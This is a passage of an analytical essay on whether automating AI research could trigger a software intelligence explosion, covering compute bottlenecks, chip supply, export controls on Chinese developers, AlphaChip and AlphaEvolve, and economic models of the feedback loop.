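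Davidson thinks the sceptic's answer conflicts with the past decade of algorithmic progress. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over that period. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is a good argument against a strict bottleneck, but Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken it. If larger training runs produced much of the measured progress, that progress could have continued even as experiments became scarcer.

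There is also direct evidence that small experiments can produce useful ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute their developers had used. Half would still have been possible if no developer had been allowed more than eight H100 chips. But among the innovations that used significant resources, compute requirements have doubled every year. Counting innovations also treats them as equally valuable, though a handful seem to produce most of the gains.

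Finally, Davidson points out that AI systems need only one route to better AI that avoids large experiments, such as improving a model's data or the software around it. He puts ρ between −0.2 and 0 and concludes that compute probably would not hold back the early stages of an explosion. The numbers support his conclusion for a tenfold increase in labour. But with a thousand times as much labour, progress at −0.2 is only a third as fast as at 0.

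Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone will at some point multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year. Ho, who leans towards strong bottlenecks, gives about 15 per cent for nearly the same outcome. At the rate behind the 22,000-fold estimate, such a gain would take eleven years, so progress would have to become eleven times as fast. This is impossible if ρ is −0.4, and would require more than a thousand times the present labour if ρ is −0.2. But Ho's best guess is that software efficiency now grows tenfold a year. At that rate the gain would take five years, so progress would have to become only five times as fast, which is just about possible even if ρ is −0.4. Much of the disagreement about an explosion is therefore about how fast software is improving today.

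### Measuring it by experiment

Past spending is weak evidence of how much experimental compute is needed, because companies never varied their labour and compute independently. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials instead, and Ho wants to see what happens to software progress when researchers run short of compute. An experimenter could randomly assign teams different compute budgets for the same problem, then compare how much each team improves a model.

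AI agents would make this more practical, because a developer can multiply their number at will. With ten times as many agents and the same compute, a team should progress 1.8 times as fast if ρ is −1 and 3.2 times as fast if ρ is 0. Distinguishing a ρ of −0.2 from 0 would be much harder, since the predicted speeds are 2.8 and 3.2 times the original. A thousandfold increase in agents would make the difference clear, with predicted speeds of 10 and 32 times the original.

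With that many agents, something other than a shortage of chips might hold them back. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that many research steps have to wait for earlier ones, and that a million agents would have to share their results and avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The compute trial would need a similar check, or the experimenters might mistake poor coordination for a lack of compute.

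Ho also proposes repeating comparisons like Gundlach and colleagues' at larger scale. One training run at their 2023 level would cost about $30,000 at typical rental prices, although finding good settings for an LSTM of that size would take many more runs. A run the size of DeepSeek-V4's would cost nearly 800 times as much for each method tested, and few organisations outside the leading developers could afford a series of them.

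## Chip supply and Chinese developers under export controls

A developer that needs more experiments can buy more chips, but only if manufacturers can produce enough of them. AI already speeds up chip design, the first step in production, but much of the work takes place in factories and on building sites, where software can save only a limited amount of time. The US government has restricted Chinese developers' access to advanced chips since October 2022, and their experience gives some idea of how much a shortage matters.

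### From design to electricity

Nvidia and Google design AI chips but do not manufacture them. Their engineers describe the circuits in a language similar to program code, test the design in simulation, and decide where each component will go. The finished design goes to a factory, usually one of TSMC's, which builds the circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data to the processor fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. A packaging plant mounts the processor and memory together, and the combined package goes into a server in a data centre.

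The times in the table are rough, and individual projects vary a lot.

| Step | Time for each design or batch | Time to add capacity | Where AI already helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 2 to 3 years | – | Layout, small circuits, writing and testing code |
| Processor manufacture | 3 to 5 months | 2 to 4 years for a factory | Calculating the masks that print circuits, spotting defects |
| Memory manufacture | 3 to 5 months | 2 to 3 years for a factory | Spotting defects |
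| Packaging and testing | 1 to 2 months | About a year | Spotting defects |
| Data centre | Weeks to 3 months to install servers | 1 to 2 years for a building | Sharing out work among machines, cooling |
| Electricity | – | 1 to 7 years for a large connection or power plant | Very little |

Companies in a hurry can shorten some of these times. Elon Musk's xAI turned a disused factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 chips in 122 days. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to put delivered hardware to work in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chip factories are much harder to rush, because only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and much of the skill of running a factory is not written down.

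### AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known attempt to automate part of chip design. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) describes how it works. It places a chip's large components, or macros, which are mostly blocks of memory. A poor arrangement makes signals travel further, which wastes time and power. 100 macros can be arranged on a grid of 1,000 squares in about 10^298 ways, far too many to try them all.

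AlphaChip treats the problem as a game. A neural network places one macro at a time, and a conventional program then fills in the much smaller components around them. The network receives a reward only at the end:

reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space, and density measures how tightly the components sit. Engineers choose the weights λ and γ. All three terms are quick estimates, because commercial design software can take many hours to calculate a layout's actual performance. The network trains on blocks from earlier chips before it is used on a new one.

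The 2021 paper reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those engineers had spent months on. Google has since used it on several generations of its TPUs, the chips it uses to train its own models. AlphaChip laid out 25 blocks for the Trillium generation, and Google says their wires were on average 6.2 per cent shorter than in the engineers' versions.

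Some chip-design researchers were unconvinced. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released and compared the method with its competitors. Simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones, mostly did better on AlphaChip's own estimates of layout quality. Commercial software mostly produced better final layouts. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues also found that Google's code used a rough layout from a commercial program, which gave the network a head start. Igor Markov, who worked for the design-software company Synopsys, published a broader critique and argued that outsiders could not check the original results.

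Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues had skipped the practice on earlier blocks, used much less compute, stopped training too soon and tested the method on outdated chip technology. They also denied that AlphaChip needed the head start.

The comparison left out pretraining on earlier chips, which is a serious flaw because learning from earlier chips was the main idea of the paper. But Google did not release a pretrained version until 2024, and its TPU designs are secret, so nobody outside the company can repeat the tests that matter most. Google's engineers keep using AlphaChip, which is good evidence that it is useful to them but weaker evidence that it beats the best alternative. Faster layout would also have a limited effect on the whole schedule. If layout took 3 months of a 30-month design project, doing it instantly would save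 a tenth of the time.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a more general tool that can improve almost any program a computer can score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how it works. An engineer writes instructions and supplies a working program and an evaluator that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve takes earlier versions from a database and has a language model propose changes. It then compiles and scores the results, and adds the best correct ones to the database. It also keeps programs that vary, for example in length, so that the search does not settle on one approach too early.

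One of AlphaEvolve's first successes was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may still have an idle processor, which no new job can use. The rule recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). The system also achieved a 23 per cent speedup in a kernel, a small program that runs constantly while Google trains its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve needed no information about the hardware because it could time each version.

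The faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent, as VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports. The two percentages imply that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of training:

share of training time = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.05

These savings are worth a lot of money to Google, but they are small compared with the growth of the chip supply. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and at that rate it grows by 0.7 per cent in less than three days.

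AlphaEvolve's first change to a chip was small. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU, and Google's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. According to Google's technical paper, the software that later turns the design code into a physical circuit also found the same saving by itself.

A year later the tool had become a regular part of designing the next TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), which reports that one of the tool's circuits, "so counterintuitive yet efficient", went directly into the silicon. The tool also took two days to find better rules for what a cache (a small, fast store of recently used data) should discard, compared with months for an earlier human effort. This is a feedback loop, in which Gemini models help to design the chips that will train later Gemini models. But people still set each goal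 and write the evaluator, and Google has not published an estimate of how much sooner the next TPU will arrive.

### How quickly the supply is growing

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and the latest figures do not yet include Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

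Most of the growth in computing power seems to come from making more chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 per cent more than in the quarter before. Their combined computing power doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, so the average chip was only about 1.2 times as powerful. These figures cover one supplier over three months and include a shift to a better chip model, so better design may usually contribute less or more than this.

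The leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the supply of chips has grown by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they will have about 80 per cent after five years. From then on, they can grow only as fast as chip production.

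Keeping up fourfold growth after that would mean more than doubling the world's spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. In June 2026, investment by five of the largest technology companies was already on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Even flat spending would keep adding chips for years, though, so a slowdown would not stop progress immediately.

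Memory is also scarce, and a better processor design does not help much without memory to package with the processor. Micron, one of the three main manufacturers, has said that high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same storage. Manufacturers that move wafers from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory therefore gain only about a third as much storage as they lose. The resulting shortage in 2026 affects makers of phones and computers as well as AI companies, and new memory factories will take years to relieve it.

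Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 25 American data centre projects in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024, according to the energy publication Heatmap. Together they would have drawn 4.7 gigawatts, more than four times as much as the 1.1-gigawatt site in Indiana that Epoch AI lists as the largest known AI data centre. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, so the loss is noticeable but not severe, and some of the developers will build elsewhere. Despite this opposition, Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

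### Cutting off rented chips

For a long time, Chinese companies could avoid the US export ban on the best Nvidia chips by renting them in other countries. On 19 November 2026, the US government introduced a rule against this. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), where

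TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operand

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the limit is about 760 H100s. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Networked data centres that share their work count as one.

For a frontier developer, 760 H100s are very few. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, they would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations, roughly the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training run. Final training runs took 12 to 23 per cent of research spending at the two Chinese companies that Denain and Wu studied. If DeepSeek's share was similar, developing the whole model on those chips would take four to eight years. A company could rent chips from several unconnected data centres,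 which would be enough for many small experiments but awkward for one large training run.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also extends the licence requirement to chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American companies. Nvidia has reportedly asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to 陳 (2026), *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*.

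Moonshot is especially vulnerable because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign suppliers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that people familiar with the company expect the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027.

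Anonymous sources forecast this delay and nobody has observed it yet, but it is plausible. If each release needed a fixed amount of computing, losing half of Moonshot's chips would double the gap between releases to a year, and losing three quarters would stretch it to two years. Moonshot is trying to avoid the delay. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Its rival Z.ai has already switched on part of a data centre that uses Chinese chips.

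Other Chinese developers face delays. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the new rule could push it into 2027. Tencent has postponed its next model, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). One of the sources on GLM-5.5 attributed the possible delay partly to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, which predate the rule.

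### What Chinese developers achieved with fewer chips

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training run used about a fiftieth as much compute as the largest known run, that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10^26 operations. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer with a fiftieth of the compute would be nearly two and a half years behind if capability depended on training compute alone.

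Chinese models seem much closer to the best closed models than their developers' training compute would suggest. In October 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills, where it matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Luo and colleagues' test of how well agents write training tasks. Z.ai says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with about 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times as large. This evidence comes from narrow tests of different companies' models.

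Kimi K3 does not show that Chinese developers managed without advanced chips. Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing it, according to a report in The Information that Cornelißen cites. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused the model's developer, Moonshot, of acquiring servers with banned Nvidia GB300 chips and using more of them in Thailand. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

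Smuggling makes the amount of compute even harder to estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Developers who are catching up also need less compute than those at the frontier, because they can learn from published research and from stronger models. Self-improvement at the frontier would therefore probably need more compute than China's success suggests.

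In another respect the Chinese case is harsher than a software intelligence explosion, because Moonshot may lose chips it already uses. Its forecast is therefore weak evidence about whether progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips. But Moonshot has capable AI agents of its own, and it still expects losing chips to slow it severely.

### Faster design with the same factories

Suppose AI takes over chip design but factories and building sites keep their present pace. A chip might take 24 months to design and another 8 to manufacture, package and install. The table shows how long it could then take to turn an idea for a better chip into a working machine.

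| Time to design a chip | Months from first idea to installed chips | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 32 | 1 |
| 12 months | 20 | 1.6 |
| 2.4 months | 10.4 | 3.1 |
| None | 8 | 4 |

Making design ten times faster achieves most of the possible gain. The table probably overstates the gain, because designers usually wait months for sample chips and may have to order new ones if they find a fault. Chip companies also work on several generations at once, so they already release new chips more often than every 32 months.

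Eight months would be a floor of the kind Ord describes. If AI systems running on each generation of chips designed the next, and chips doubled in power every eight months, they would become about 2.8 times as powerful each year. That is far faster than the present improvement in computing power per dollar, which Epoch AI puts at about 30 per cent a year and Genewein and colleagues at 50 per cent. But it would be exponential growth at a constant rate. Doubling the power with every generation is also optimistic, because many past gains came from smaller transistors and better memory, which depend on the factories.

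If AI found a design that got twice as much computing from the same wafers, memory and electricity, developers would gain about as much as they now do from nine months of growth in chip sales. A tenfold improvement would equal two and a half years of that growth. The benefit would spread quickly, because at 2025's rate of growth two thirds of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old. But each such improvement raises the output of existing factories once, and does not shorten the two to four years needed to build another.

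## An economic model of the whole feedback loop

Researchers, chips, experiments and data affect how fast AI improves, and better AI can make each more productive or easier to pay for. Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects in one economic model and ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute. They tentatively conclude that the feedback is still too weak for this but is getting stronger.

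### From human research to AI research

The model starts from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in general:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the speed at which it improves, and L is research labour. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ / A^β. If β is above 0 and research labour is fixed, this rate falls as A rises. If λ and β are both 1, research labour has to double every time efficiency doubles to keep the growth rate constant. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have also needed more and more research to keep growing at the same rate.

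The next step adds AI capability, C, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. More capable AI then helps people to improve the algorithms. With labour and training compute fixed, progress accelerates if

(1 − β) + (response of Ȧ to C) × (response of C to A) > 1

where each response is an elasticity, the percentage change that follows from a 1 per cent change in the other quantity. The feedback through AI therefore has to be stronger than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

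Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers make AI twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18. Those doublings take 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the next two take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

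AI does all the research in both cases, so fully automating research does not guarantee that progress accelerates, contrary to Good's original argument. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

The infinity at eight months comes from the form of the equation. In models like this one, any growth that keeps accelerating reaches infinity in finite time, but Ord shows that this is not true in general. If Ȧ = A log A, for example, A grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every date. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish self-sustaining acceleration from an intelligence explosion.

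The full model adds data, experimental compute and inference compute (the computing power that runs AI researchers). The condition stays the same, but a shortage can weaken the responses in it. If people have to choose every experiment, or there are too few chips to run them, greater capability adds less to research. If data or training compute is scarce, better algorithms add less to capability. The condition could therefore hold for a while and then fail.

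### The condition and its calibration

To use historical data, Cunningham and colleagues combine labour and the two kinds of research compute into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes a product of three terms:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises if research effort rises by 1 per cent. The middle term measures how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable, and the last term measures how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. Like k in Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor analogy, the product of the three terms gives the size of the further improvement that each improvement causes.

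They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. When growth is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume both tripled every year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

The response of capability comes from comparing models' scores with their training compute. A 1 per cent increase in compute goes with about 0.065 more points on the index, which is 6.5 in the model's units. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so tripling either would add about 7 points. Research effort then has to respond by at least

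1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

or about 15 per cent for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from one to the other made its research 15 per cent more productive.

The actual response seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9 per cent a point, and the product of the three terms is

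1 × (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

At this strength, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.56 per cent, then 0.31 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. The feedback more than doubles the eventual effect of human discoveries, but it would fade without a growing supply of people or chips.

Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Using the twofold gain from METR's survey of technical workers would lower it to about 4 per cent. A gain in the work people do also raises total research output by a smaller proportion, because research needs compute as well as labour.

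But 9 per cent is also an average, and the response has probably risen over the period. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2 to 8 per cent in a year.

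This matters because the condition depends on what the next point of capability adds. Suppose the last 8 of the 16 points had produced the whole fourfold gain. Each of those points would then have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. If the gain had been twofold, each would have added 9 per cent. The calibration is therefore better evidence about the past two years as a whole than about the present.

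Spending offers another way to estimate the response. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the importance of an input roughly equals its share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the share spent on running AI researchers by a factor for how much capability is worth compared with extra copies. They put this factor between 0.15 and 0.3, based on estimates from 2023. Even at 0.3, a developer would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers for the product to reach 0.15. No developer publishes this share.

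### How fast algorithms improve

METR describes the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". The most uncertain link is how strongly research effort responds to capability, but the return to research is also partly a guess. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI. Staff and chips both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort did too.

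Estimates of algorithmic progress vary even more. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about governments' ability to restrain AI, cites a range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. These estimates often measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds 1.6-fold a year with data quantity and model size held fixed, which leaves out much of what developers gain from better data and larger scale. The calibration uses an estimate of threefold progress in pretraining. Anson Ho's tenfold estimate for Epoch AI covers everything developers do to improve their software.

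The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls, which is a poor guide to progress at the frontier because catching up is easier. Extrapolating from short comparisons can also mislead. A fivefold saving in a single month would work out at 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against this.

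The table shows how the threshold changes if research effort still triples every year and the response of capability stays at 6.5.

| What the estimate covers | Algorithmic progress a year | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 0.4 | 36% |
| Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| All software progress | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
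| Catching up with existing models | 60-fold | 3.7 | 4% |

With tenfold progress, the 9 per cent response would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the 4 per cent response would not. The conclusion that the feedback is too weak therefore depends heavily on a 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress. But if software is now improving faster partly because research effort is growing faster, the return to research may not have risen much. The 100-fold increase in OpenAI's use of coding models suggests that effort may be growing faster.

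The response of capability is the best-measured term, but its value of 6.5 probably includes some of the benefit of extra data, because developers who used more compute usually used more text as well. If the supply of useful data stopped growing, better algorithms might add less to capability than the calibration assumes. The model's diagrams include data, but the calibration has no separate number for it because there are hardly any estimates of what developers spend on it.

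The response would also be lower if, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, many algorithmic gains depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this dependence might be partly a matter of choice, because developers had more and more chips and looked for algorithms that used them well. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that made better use of small training runs.

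Much of this uncertainty exists because developers keep the relevant figures private. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of recent models, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they split research spending among staff, experiments, data and running AI. Cunningham and colleagues also want to know what share of technical advances AI produces. A randomised trial could measure how much more researchers achieve with a slightly better model. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

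### Temporary spurts and narrow progress

A product above 1 today would not guarantee lasting acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the cost of that process cuts the total from $100 million to $75 million. The next two halvings cut it to $62.5 million and then to about $56 million. However good AI becomes at its half of the work, training never costs less than $50 million. In the model's terms,

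1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. As A₂ grows, further improvements to it have less and less effect on A. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the cost of training instead of researchers' time. Progress could speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

A spurt can also end because there is little left to improve. If a kernel already uses half of a chip's theoretical computing power, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

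METR found a similar pattern in an experiment on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors could still find improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents' results fit the idea that AI agents quickly use up the easy gains, but they are only modest evidence about frontier research because they come from a single run on a program that people had already tuned.

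Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities have to improve for the loop to continue. An AI system could keep getting better at speeding up code, designing training methods and proving theorems while remaining mediocre at running a business or advising a patient. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate, but broad capability might not, especially if it depended on data that better algorithms could not replace.

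They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. This would fit the contrast between AI's results in mathematics and its results when Epoch AI tested it on Epoch's own work. But the acceleration might not stay narrow, because a narrow system could discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples. That would reduce the need for human data in every other field.

Researchers disagree about how important data is to the narrow loop. Beren Millidge, whom the paper cites, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely. Cunningham and colleagues take a position in between. They think developers can gain only once from better filtering of pretraining text, but that AI systems could help build the environments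 used in later training.

### Paying for more chips and data

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips, but revenue from better AI can buy more. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Extra training compute makes models more capable directly, and extra research compute helps find better algorithms. The revenue can also pay for expert data, which would ease the shortage that Mercor's business depends on.

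These loops add to the one through algorithms, so progress could accelerate even if the software loop alone were too weak. Let y be the response of a developer's budget to one more point of capability. Suppose compute makes up two thirds of research spending and grows in step with the budget. Using the calibration's other numbers and leaving out data, the condition is roughly

0.56 + 6.5y × (1 + 2/3) > 1

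which holds if each point raises the budget by more than about 4 per cent. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Even a single tripling over the 16 points between the two Claude models would be about 7 per cent a point.

On these numbers the wider loop would already be strong enough, but they overstate its strength. Some revenue growth comes from customers adopting AI that already exists, and much of the money developers spend comes from investors. More importantly, developers as a group can't buy chips faster than factories make them. Cunningham and colleagues left these loops out of their calibration partly because they are slower.

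*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy. In its simulation, full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead to a mathematical singularity within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50 per cent chance that the software loop sustains acceleration by itself, compared with about 65 per cent for better chip technology and about 80 per cent for greater chip production. The loops that seem most likely to sustain acceleration therefore depend most on factories.

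### Acceleration before full automation

Progress can accelerate while people still do some of the research, as long as their share of the work shrinks fast enough. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI calculates how fast it must shrink. He assumes that AI can do research tasks that take a human expert up to a certain amount of time. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of this limit automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. If people do 20 per cent of the work now, they will do 8 per cent after one doubling and 3.2 per cent after two, but their share will never reach zero.

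Tadepalli finds that AI also has to become more efficient to run. If it only learns to do more tasks, developers must spread the same chips over more work, and if it only becomes more efficient, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress. The returns to both kinds of progress must exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of cases, and efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of cases.

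Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out compute shortages. It also assumes that longer tasks are harder to automate, though choosing a good research problem may take an expert very little time and still be difficult to automate.

Eth and Davidson are more optimistic than Cunningham and colleagues, partly because they ask a different question. They assume that AI has already automated all AI research and estimate how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Their best guess is 1 to 4 based on past progress, and 0.5 to 2 after accounting for a fixed stock of chips. Progress accelerates if the value is above 1. A product of 0.56 for today's partly automated research doesn't rule out a value above 1 once research is fully automated.

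Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, arrive at a median estimate of 1.2 within this range. They start with computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research, and adjust that figure step by step.

| Adjustment | Estimated return |
|---|---|
| Starting point from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
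| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy gains on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The adjustments are large enough to move the result across the threshold. Without the doubling for capability, for example, the final figure would be about 0.6 and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden therefore give a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, and estimate about a 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates at first.

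They also expect automation to make software progress about eight times as fast at the outset, so AI could advance a lot even if progress later slows. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year at about 60 per cent, and of more than ten years' progress at about 20 per cent. For both estimates, they assume that AI can replace every researcher with 30 equally capable copies working at 30 times human speed, and that no remaining need for people slows the copies down.

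## Davidson's argument that data delays but does not stop acceleration

Davidson and Houlden's estimates leave out the possibility that the need for human data might slow AI systems down even after they had replaced human researchers. Davidson considered this possibility in a September 2026 essay for Forethought and concluded that data shortages would slow a software intelligence explosion but would not stop it from accelerating. He would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long.

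Davidson divides future progress into three phases. In the first, developers keep scaling up their models until AI matches people at AI research. In the second, a software intelligence explosion takes place inside data centres. In the third, AI systems learn the other jobs in the economy. His conclusion is about the second phase. He is less confident about the first, where he thinks a lack of data could cause a significant delay.

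### Quantity, quality and coverage

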